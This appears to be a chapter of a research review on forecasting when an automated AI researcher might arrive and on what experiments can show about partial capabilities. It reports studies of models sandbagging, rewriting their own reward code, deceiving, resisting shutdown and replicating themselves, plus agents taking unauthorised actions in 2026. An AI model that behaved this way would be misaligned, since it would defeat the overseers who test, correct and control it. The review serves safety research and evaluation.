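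The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Statisticians can count deaths and estimate losses, but they have no agreed measure of damage to democracy, so it may never be possible to score some of these forecasts. Also, more rounds of discussion can't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

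Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute puts new questions to the same people, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel includes experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, as well as members of the public and "superforecasters", people with the best records in earlier forecasting contests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a single median shows.

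Participants on forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and on prediction markets, where people bet on events, can change their forecasts whenever there is news. But these sites cover a limited range of questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, also complains that participants exploit loopholes in the resolution criteria.

A scenario is a story about how the future might unfold. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, written with Scott Alexander, which describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research. Unlike a list of dates, a scenario can show how one development would lead to another. But every added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is 35%.

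### How wording can move a date by decades

In 2023, AI Impacts asked people to forecast two similar-sounding events. The first, "high-level machine intelligence", is when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, "full automation of labour", is when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. AI Impacts told respondents to consider only whether each would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

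The 69-year gap makes little sense if taken literally, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Before answering the question about all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name a job that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Some people may also have thought about adoption despite the instructions. Finally, people were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks.

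Forecast dates also depended on how the question was asked, even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the participants estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach fixed levels, such as 50%. The others estimated the probability for fixed years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years, and the second group's after 34. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave the two equal weight. The published date of 2047 depends partly on that decision.

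People also don't seem to base their general forecasts on specific ones. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The specific answers are more useful for judging when an automated researcher might exist. The 2023 participants expected AI to be able to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper in 12 years, and to research and write one in 19 years, around 2042.

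A badly worded question can also mislead the people who asked it. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, initially said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would write prize-worthy novels and reduce years of research to days or weeks. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* (2025) reproduced the question, which had instead asked what percentage of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best match at the end of 2030.

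An expert who was certain that progress would be slow, but who expected a fifth of the panel to choose "rapid", would have answered 20% for that scenario. The institute later revised its description of the result. The critic also objected that even the "slow" scenario was close to AGI, so people who expected much less had no suitable answer.

### Current dates

AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026 and announced it in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the dates, which come from answers collected in December 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The Metaculus dates come from the site's list of AGI questions in July 2026.

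| Forecasters | When they answered | Event | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |
| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
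| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | Up to July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a set of tests on a computer | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | Up to July 2026 | "General AI", which must also assemble a model car | October 2032 |

Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

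The panel's median date for AGI was 2050, but that date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The forecasts therefore imply an overall chance by 2050 of about 80% of 50%, or 40%. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 75% chance by 2065, which makes the overall chance 60%. If the probability rises steadily between those dates, it reaches 50% in about 2057. These estimates are rough because they combine medians that may come from different people.

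Metaculus has the earliest dates because its tests are much narrower than a requirement to outperform people in every office job. But different definitions can't explain why AI Impacts has an earlier date than the panel. AI Impacts included physical tasks and required machines to be cheaper than people, so its standard is higher in most respects. Its respondents also answered more than a year earlier, before any AI had won a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.

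Some of the difference probably comes from who answered. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% responded. AI Impacts considers researchers at the leading companies underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences it sampled. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so people especially interested in AI probably answer the AI questions more often.

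*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field for the RAND Corporation. Language models drafted most of the text, and RAND staff directed and checked it. The review found that people with similar training often disagree strongly, even when they use the same definition of AGI and sometimes when they work in the same organisation and look at the same data. It also found that forecast dates for AGI had moved earlier across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. This shared shift is some evidence that AI is progressing faster than people expected, but the methods are not fully independent because forecasters read the same news and each other's forecasts.

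Older surveys didn't always give later dates. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from more than a decade ago in which experts expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. The survey defined this as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a lower standard than AI Impacts used.

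The newest survey uses an even lower standard for AGI and gives much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the website Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the researchers, 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Yet 52% said that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but the 22% who said AGI already existed, when most forecasters place it in the future, show how much the answers depend on the definition.

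### How forecasters did on recent AI progress

The best-documented test is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By the time the institute published its assessment, 38 of the questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities forecasters had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

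| What happened | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score that AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

For the Olympiad question, these probabilities give Brier scores of about 0.84 for the specialists and 0.95 for the superforecasters, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%. The four failures are related, because someone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four questions wrong.

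Later forecasts were more accurate. On 12 July 2025, about a week before the Olympiad result, traders on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* put the chance of gold by the end of the year at 45%. They had three more years of evidence than the tournament forecasters, including AI's silver-medal result in 2024, so the comparison doesn't show that traders are more skilful.

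The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so forecasters don't underestimate new technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

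Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't occur. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and perhaps slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend. Experts may therefore add little when a good trend exists. They are more useful for questions that no trend covers, but their accuracy is also hardest to check on those questions.

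Newer forecasts have also been too cautious. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the best score that AI would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecasts as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than forecast. This is a small sample for judging the forecasts, because the set had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment on the article. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the experts had expected about two in 2026.

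In spring 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success. The median expert expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts also gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings from Mythos Preview's result, which would take less than six months if the horizon doubles every four months and about ten months if it doubles every seven. The experts' 2030 forecast would therefore be right only if growth slowed sharply.

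Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd, even though his March 2025 article had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd calculates that a forecaster would have done well to assume that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take between six and eighteen months, or up to three times as long.

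*AI 2027* was also too optimistic. When its authors graded the scenario against events, they found that progress on the measures they could check had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. A later grading put it at about 75%. The scenario had AI surpassing the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% to 75% of the forecast pace, AI would reach that milestone between late 2027 and spring 2028. The authors graded their own work, so they may have judged unclear cases generously, but their error was still much smaller than the superforecasters' error on the Olympiad.

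Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, checked its claims and found that most of the technical ones were right. The scenario described chatbots that would write notes to themselves while reasoning and later develop into agents, and it estimated the computing power of the largest training run in 2024. Its claims about politics, international relations and culture mostly failed. Nardo argues that these areas will increasingly determine what happens with AI, so people who were good at predicting the technology may be less accurate from now on. For example, a government might restrict large training runs, which could delay an automated researcher beyond the date a good technical forecast suggests.

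### Forecasts over decades

Earlier AI researchers often made the opposite mistake and expected advances too soon. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person could do within twenty years. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and predictions that had already failed were similar to those whose dates had not yet passed.

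A forecast date that stays twenty years away can reflect habit more than evidence. Twenty years is soon enough to seem important but late enough that nobody will check the forecast during the forecaster's career. The recent AI Impacts surveys don't quite follow this pattern. Portfolio notes that the expected date moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one, which shortened the wait from 45 years to 18. But 18 years is within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be common, and the next few surveys will show whether the wait keeps shrinking or stays about the same.

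Luke Muehlhauser concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), written for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, that existing studies tell us little about how well people can forecast ten or more years ahead. Most of the old forecasts he found were too vague to score, and very few gave a probability. Without probabilities, nobody can check calibration, and it is hard to compare people who answered questions of different difficulty.

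In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Shannon Fye and colleagues compared technology forecasts with what happened. They found that quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones, and that short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Expert forecasts had the highest share of predicted events that eventually happened, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when. Forecasters were about as likely to expect an event too early as too late, so there was no general bias to correct.

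These results suggest giving experts' forecasts more weight on whether an automated researcher will exist than on the year it will arrive. But Fye and colleagues could score only sufficiently specific forecasts, which may have been more accurate than the vague ones. Predictions of a faster processor or a cheaper battery are also easier to base on data than predictions of a machine with good judgement.

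Science-fiction writers have also made serious predictions in essays and interviews. The consultancy Arb Research collected those of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein and judged whether they had come true. Of the predictions it could score, nearly half of Asimov's and Clarke's were correct, compared with about a third of Heinlein's. Even so, all three did much better than they would have by inventing futures at random.

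These percentages are not directly comparable with a superforecaster's record, because the writers seldom gave probabilities and could raise their share of correct predictions by choosing easy ones. Arb Research also had to interpret vague statements decades later, knowing what had happened. A writer's overall record is a poor guide to any single prediction, as the mixed results of Clarke's satellite article show.

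### Trusting a forecast of something unbuilt

In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions with known answers had almost no correlation with their views about the risks to humanity by 2100. The results therefore don't support relying on the forecasters with the best short-term records to predict distant events. Accurate forecasters can still disagree about the distant future, and nobody can yet tell which of them is right. The next group of questions will have answers in 2030, when researchers can check whether short-term skill carries over to forecasts made eight years ahead.

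Forecasting skill extends some way into the future. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. AI systems may now forecast as well as superforecasters. In September 2026, one won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, and others came second and fifth.

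AI forecasters have an advantage over people because developers can give a system only the information available before a past event, see what it would have predicted, and improve its instructions. This works for elections and prices, which have many past examples, but there is no past example of an automated AI researcher. Alexander, who is enthusiastic about AI forecasters, says that researchers still need to learn how quickly the systems' accuracy declines on less conventional questions. These include questions about the effects of an event that may never happen, such as whether a safety rule would delay the automated researcher. A government that asked this could check the answer against only one outcome, because it would either adopt the rule or not.

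Moving every date earlier to correct for the recent bias is also unreliable. This would have improved most forecasts of benchmark scores in the 2020s, but it would have made Simon's 1965 forecast even worse. A bias measured over a few years of rapid progress may not last if progress slows, and forecasters may overcorrect on their own after being embarrassed.

Recent forecasting records show that a low probability from experts is poor evidence that an AI capability is far away. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold, and it happened within three years. A government that waits until most experts expect the automated researcher within a year or two might therefore have very little time to prepare. The records are also much too weak to justify a plan that depends on the system arriving in one particular year, whether 2028 or 2042.

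Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts as military planners treat possible wars, by preparing for a serious and plausible contingency without first agreeing on its exact probability. This approach doesn't require a precise date, but it still requires judgement about what is plausible. Forecasts are most useful here when they include the reasons behind them. For example, an expert might expect an automated researcher in 2028 because agents will soon choose good questions. Others can test that ability now instead of waiting until 2028 to check the forecast.

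## What can experiments show about a capability that is only partly there?

Researchers can start testing for an automated AI researcher before one exists by measuring current models on the smaller abilities it would need, such as choosing a promising question. They can also train or prompt a model to produce a small example of behaviour they expect from future systems. These experiments can show that an ability exists or that a behaviour can occur. It is much harder to show that a model would do the same in ordinary use, without being set up to.

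Many of these experiments concern dangerous capabilities, because companies and governments want a warning before these capabilities appear. For example, researchers have tested whether AI might deceive its developers, copy itself to other computers or help a beginner make a virus.

### Measuring precursors

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) describes precursors as components that a model needs before it can do something more advanced. An automated researcher, for example, would have to write code, run experiments, judge which approaches deserve more work and recognise a good answer. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could write code and run experiments, but they had poor judgement. A model without a necessary component can't have the full capability, but having one component doesn't mean it has the others.

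Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, propose ordering precursors by how close each is to the final capability. A company would report each precursor as soon as its internal tests found it, so the authorities would receive a series of early warnings.

This works only if the precursor appears early enough. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes two ways the method could fail. A company might test its models every six months, expecting a precursor to appear a year before the dangerous capability. If the real gap is three months, a model could acquire both between one test and the next. A single improvement could also produce the precursor and the full capability together. For instance, a better memory might let an agent keep track of a long project and also notice that its approach is failing.

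For more than two years, the UK government has followed the precursors of self-replication, in which a model would copy itself onto other computers and keep running there. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) tracks these precursors with a benchmark called RepliBench. Its tasks cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it and keeping it running. On 11 of the benchmark's 20 tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

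Even so, the institute judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in the real world. The tests are simplified, and a real system would have to complete all the steps in order while avoiding detection. Models did best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves and keep their access.

An average hides this kind of weakness. A model might have a 90% chance of success at each of two early steps, 40% at the next and 20% at the last. Its average would be 60%, but if the steps are independent, its chance of completing all four would be only about 6%. The rise from 5% to 60% is therefore good evidence that the components are improving, but much weaker evidence of progress on the whole sequence.

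The institute also found no model trying to replicate itself spontaneously. RepliBench measures what a model can do when given the task, which is different from what it tends to do by itself, called its propensity.

A low score on a precursor test is not fully reassuring either. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability. A poor harness can hide an ability, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute confirmed that some models can sandbag when instructed to. It then used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no model reasoning about sandbagging without such an instruction. But the monitor could detect only reasoning that a model wrote down, and the institute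 acknowledges that it may have missed some cases.

### Producing the behaviour on purpose

Medical researchers often study a human disease by giving mice a similar one. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger uses this comparison to explain "model organisms", AI models in which researchers deliberately produce a fault to study it. The fault is usually some form of misalignment, meaning the model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

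Researchers could instead look for faults that arise naturally, but they often don't know what is actually happening in such cases and can't control the other factors. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives this as the reason for using model organisms. One of its organisms learns from conversations in which the user always gives a correct answer and the model confirms it. The model could learn to confirm correct answers or to agree with whatever the user says. To find out which, the researchers give it wrong answers. If it confirms those too, it has become sycophantic, even though its training included no examples of agreeing with a false statement.

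Model organisms can also reveal things that experts did not expect. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of examples. When those examples contain harmful material about one subject, the model can start to behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues note in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the discovery became public found the result highly unexpected.

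*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measures the effect in three models, which researchers had fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports material. Each model answered 168 questions outside its training subject eight times, for 1,344 answers per model. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial one 34.5% and the sports one 27.3%. These experiments show that narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour. The rates can't be assumed to hold for ordinary chatbots, because their developers would not normally choose such training material.

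How much a model organism shows about ordinary models depends on how artificial it is. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), researchers at Anthropic describe a range of experiments. At one end, they push a model hard towards the behaviour being studied, which proves only that the behaviour is possible. At the other, the behaviour arises in realistic training despite the developers' efforts to prevent it, which is evidence that it is likely. The researchers suggest using the amount of unrealistic steering needed to produce a failure to estimate how far away that failure is. This measure is sensible, but it depends partly on the experimenters' skill, since a better-designed prompt might need less steering.

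Model organisms can also provide evidence against a risk. If researchers built many models that behaved well in testing and badly after release, and standard safety training removed the bad behaviour from all of them, this would suggest that such behaviour is unlikely to survive in practice. Uuk and colleagues describe a contrasting result from Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some of the models then rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. They did so less than 1% of the time, but further safety training did not eliminate the behaviour.

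Several readers of the 2023 proposal doubted how much such experiments could show. One argued that they show what a model can do when its training allows it, but very little about what it "wants" to do. Another was sceptical that researchers could learn much about events outside the laboratory from the most artificial experiments, but expected the more realistic ones to provide reasonable evidence.

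Researchers can also draw wrong conclusions when they look inside a model organism. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding that the results of such studies depend strongly and unpredictably on how the model was trained. A pattern that researchers find inside it may come from their training method rather than from the fault. The paper proposes checking whether the organism's internal activity and written reasoning still look natural. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a treatment works in mice with an artificial version of a disease but fails in people.

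Experimenters can also read too much into what a model does. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Summerfield and colleagues say that the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. Researchers who study scheming risk the same mistakes. For example, if someone tells a model to achieve a goal by any means and it lies, it may just be following instructions. A good experiment would also test the model without that instruction.

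### Grading the evidence for loss of control

Uuk and colleagues carried out the most systematic assessment of these experiments. They examined evidence for loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to assess this risk. The researchers used earlier accounts of how loss of control might happen to identify eight properties that could contribute to it, then looked for studies of each.

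They chose 19 studies, mainly influential ones that addressed the risk directly. Some covered several properties, so there were 25 combinations of a study and a property to assess. For each combination, three of the researchers independently rated three kinds of validity:

- **Construct validity** is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. A test of deception has poor construct validity if a model could get the same result by following instructions.
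- **Content validity** is whether the test covers all the important aspects. A test of deception that looks only for false statements would miss a model that hides its abilities.
- **External validity** is whether the result would hold outside the test, for example when a company uses the model for its normal work.

Each score was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", according to the majority view. The three scores and the direction of the result then determined the study's grade.

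| Scores for the three kinds of validity | Result supports the property | Result counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Any "insufficient" | Speculative | Speculative |
| No "insufficient" and at least two "caution" | Weakly plausible | Weakly implausible |
| No "insufficient" and at least two "reasonable" | Highly plausible | Highly implausible |

A 2025 study by Phuong and colleagues tested whether frontier models have situational awareness, meaning that they know what they are and what situation they are in, and can act on that knowledge. The models failed the tests, so the result counted against the property. For both construct and content validity, two raters chose "reasonable" and one chose "caution", so both scores were "reasonable". All three raters chose "caution" for external validity because the tests took place in a restricted environment. With two "reasonable" scores and none "insufficient",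 the study was graded as evidence that situational awareness is highly implausible. None of the other 18 studies earned a "highly" grade in either direction.

The same paper tested whether models could act stealthily, which the researchers counted as evidence about strategic deception. That test received "caution" for all three kinds of validity, so its negative result supported only a "weakly implausible" rating. Grading each property separately prevents a strong test of one ability from making a weaker test of another look better than it is.

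Uuk and colleagues graded each property by combining the grades of its studies. A property is highly plausible if at least one study is graded highly plausible and none is graded weakly or highly implausible. It is weakly plausible if the best evidence is weak but mostly supports it. The same rules apply in reverse to implausible properties. A property is speculative if its studies are all speculative or conflict in roughly equal numbers. The researchers also worked out how the grades would change if the raters had been stricter or more generous.

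| Property | What a model with it would do | Results for / against | Grade | Stricter to more generous rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Plan and pursue goals by itself | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Create and maintain copies of itself | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization | Pursue a wrong goal that happened to work well in training | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
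| Persuasion | Change people's minds | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploit flaws in how developers score its work | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resist being shut down | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Know and use facts about itself and its situation | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
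| Strategic deception | Create false beliefs to achieve something | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

Strategic deception has the broadest support and is the only property that stays at least weakly plausible under strict rating. But in most of the deception studies, researchers had told the model to pursue a goal or strongly guided it towards deception. The evidence for agency includes two METR studies of time horizons. The raters graded the original study weakly plausible and the comparison across fields speculative. Both show models completing technical tasks, but neither tests whether this ability extends to very different work, such as manipulating people.

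The two studies of replication reached opposite conclusions. Pan and colleagues tested a few scenarios that combined several steps and reported that models had copied themselves. Black and colleagues used RepliBench to test many separate steps and found that models still fell short of replication. Neither study showed a model replicating itself through a realistic series of obstacles. The disagreement is partly about what counts as replication, since a model might copy itself in a prepared environment but be unable to pay for a server.

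Scores were also rising quickly on the benchmark that produced the negative result. The UK AI Security Institute's figure of over 60% comes from 11 of the RepliBench tests. A study that finds an ability missing in one generation of models is therefore weak evidence about whether the next generation will have it.

The evidence on situational awareness is the most contested. The studies supporting it found that models could recognise tests or describe behaviour they had learned in training. However, a model might recognise a public test because it had seen the questions before, or repeat a familiar description without real knowledge of itself. The study by Phuong and colleagues dealt with this problem better than the others, and its grade decided the outcome. Without that study, there would be two weak studies on each side, and the rules would classify situational awareness as speculative.

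The UK AI Security Institute reports that models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, and that a few recognized its own tests and behaved differently. This doesn't contradict the negative grade, because a model could notice tests and still lack other parts of situational awareness, such as knowledge of its own inner workings.

The raters agreed fairly well. All three gave the same rating for 60% of the 75 scores, and two of the three agreed on nearly all the rest. But 79% of their ratings were "caution", so some agreement would be expected by chance. Two people who chose "caution" at random 79% of the time would both choose it in 62% of cases. Fleiss' kappa, a standard statistic that corrects for chance, was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. Another statistic, which handles such lopsided ratings better, was 0.67. AI models had also suggested possible weaknesses in each study,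 which gave the raters a partly shared source of ideas.

The grades describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability that a property will appear. A property could be almost certain to appear and still be graded "weakly plausible" because nobody has tested it well. Uuk and colleagues don't combine the eight grades into a probability of losing control, since nobody knows how the properties would interact. They do describe the overall evidence for loss of control as weakly plausible, because no property received a stronger positive grade.

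The assessment covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it contains no evidence about GPT-6 Astra or other models from 2026. The choice of studies probably favoured striking positive results, because these attract the most attention. Even with this tilt towards alarming findings, the assessment graded no property as highly plausible, which makes the weak grades more notable.

### Can the evidence become much stronger?

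No study received a "reasonable" score for external validity. Uuk and colleagues argue that this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties. The most realistic test of replication would be to give a capable model access to the open internet and real money and see whether it spread. If it did, the researchers might be unable to stop it. Responsible researchers therefore use closed environments and simplified tasks, which leave some doubt about what would happen elsewhere. In such cases, realistic evidence may be missing because collecting it would be unsafe, rather than because the capability is absent.

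This is a good reason not to demand a full demonstration before taking precautions. But people could also use the argument to defend a false claim, by saying that a danger is real but too risky to test. Researchers can reduce this problem by naming a component that the dangerous capability requires and testing it safely. If models keep failing at it even with good tools and many attempts, this counts against the claim for those models.

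The limit on external validity also doesn't explain why the positive grades are so weak. A study can receive "caution" for external validity and still earn a "highly" grade, because the rules require only two "reasonable" scores. Seven of the 25 combinations had a "reasonable" score for construct validity, but only the situational awareness tests by Phuong and colleagues also had one for content validity. Researchers could therefore earn stronger grades by testing more aspects of a property, without making their experiments more dangerous.

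Events outside the laboratory can supply evidence that experiments can't. In July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions against real computer systems. These incidents add to the evidence that harmful behaviour can arise without anyone deliberately producing it, although they don't show how often it will. Uuk and colleagues recommend incident reporting to collect this kind of evidence, but warn that people might not detect the most severe incidents or be able to recover from them.

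### When a model's ability has to help a person

Researchers can sometimes make a test more realistic by using a safer substitute for the dangerous task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this to test whether language models help beginners with complex laboratory work. Models already outperformed experts on some written biology tests, so researchers and policymakers feared that the models could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus.

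The eight-week trial took place in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and received training only in safety and the use of AI. Their five tasks represented steps in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

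Random assignment gives a trial internal validity, which means that researchers can attribute a difference between the groups to the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes this from external validity. A trial can show that AI made a difference to its participants without showing that it would help other people or that a newer model would have the same effect.

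The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759), so the trial found no evidence that AI helped people complete the whole sequence.

AI may still have had an effect, since so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could have missed it. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would detect the effect only about 36% of the time.

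The researchers had planned for much higher success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and superforecasters had separately predicted 12% and 27%. Forecasters have usually underestimated how well models would do on benchmarks, but here they overestimated how much people would achieve with a model's help. A model's ability to answer written test questions correctly doesn't help a beginner who asks it the wrong question or can't carry out its advice.

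There were some signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. An analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the plausible values ranged from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

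The participants' experience helps explain the modest results. Models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes in genetic design, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a physical technique that is hard to describe in words. During the trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, and the group without it increasingly believed that it would have helped.

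The UK AI Security Institute obtained more positive results for some parts of the work. Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The institute also reports that beginners in its internal studies succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with AI, and that heavier users were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link in cell culture. The link the institute found doesn't prove that AI caused the success, since motivated people may both use the model more and work harder.

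The two sets of results are compatible because writing a plan is only one part of laboratory work. A person also has to choose the right materials, handle them correctly and recognise when something has gone wrong. The trial left out some difficulties of a real attempt, such as setting up a laboratory and obtaining the materials. But the participants were beginners using general-purpose models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. A trained biologist, or a beginner with a newer model and better tools, might benefit much more.

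## How do AI companies and regulators choose which future capabilities to prepare for?

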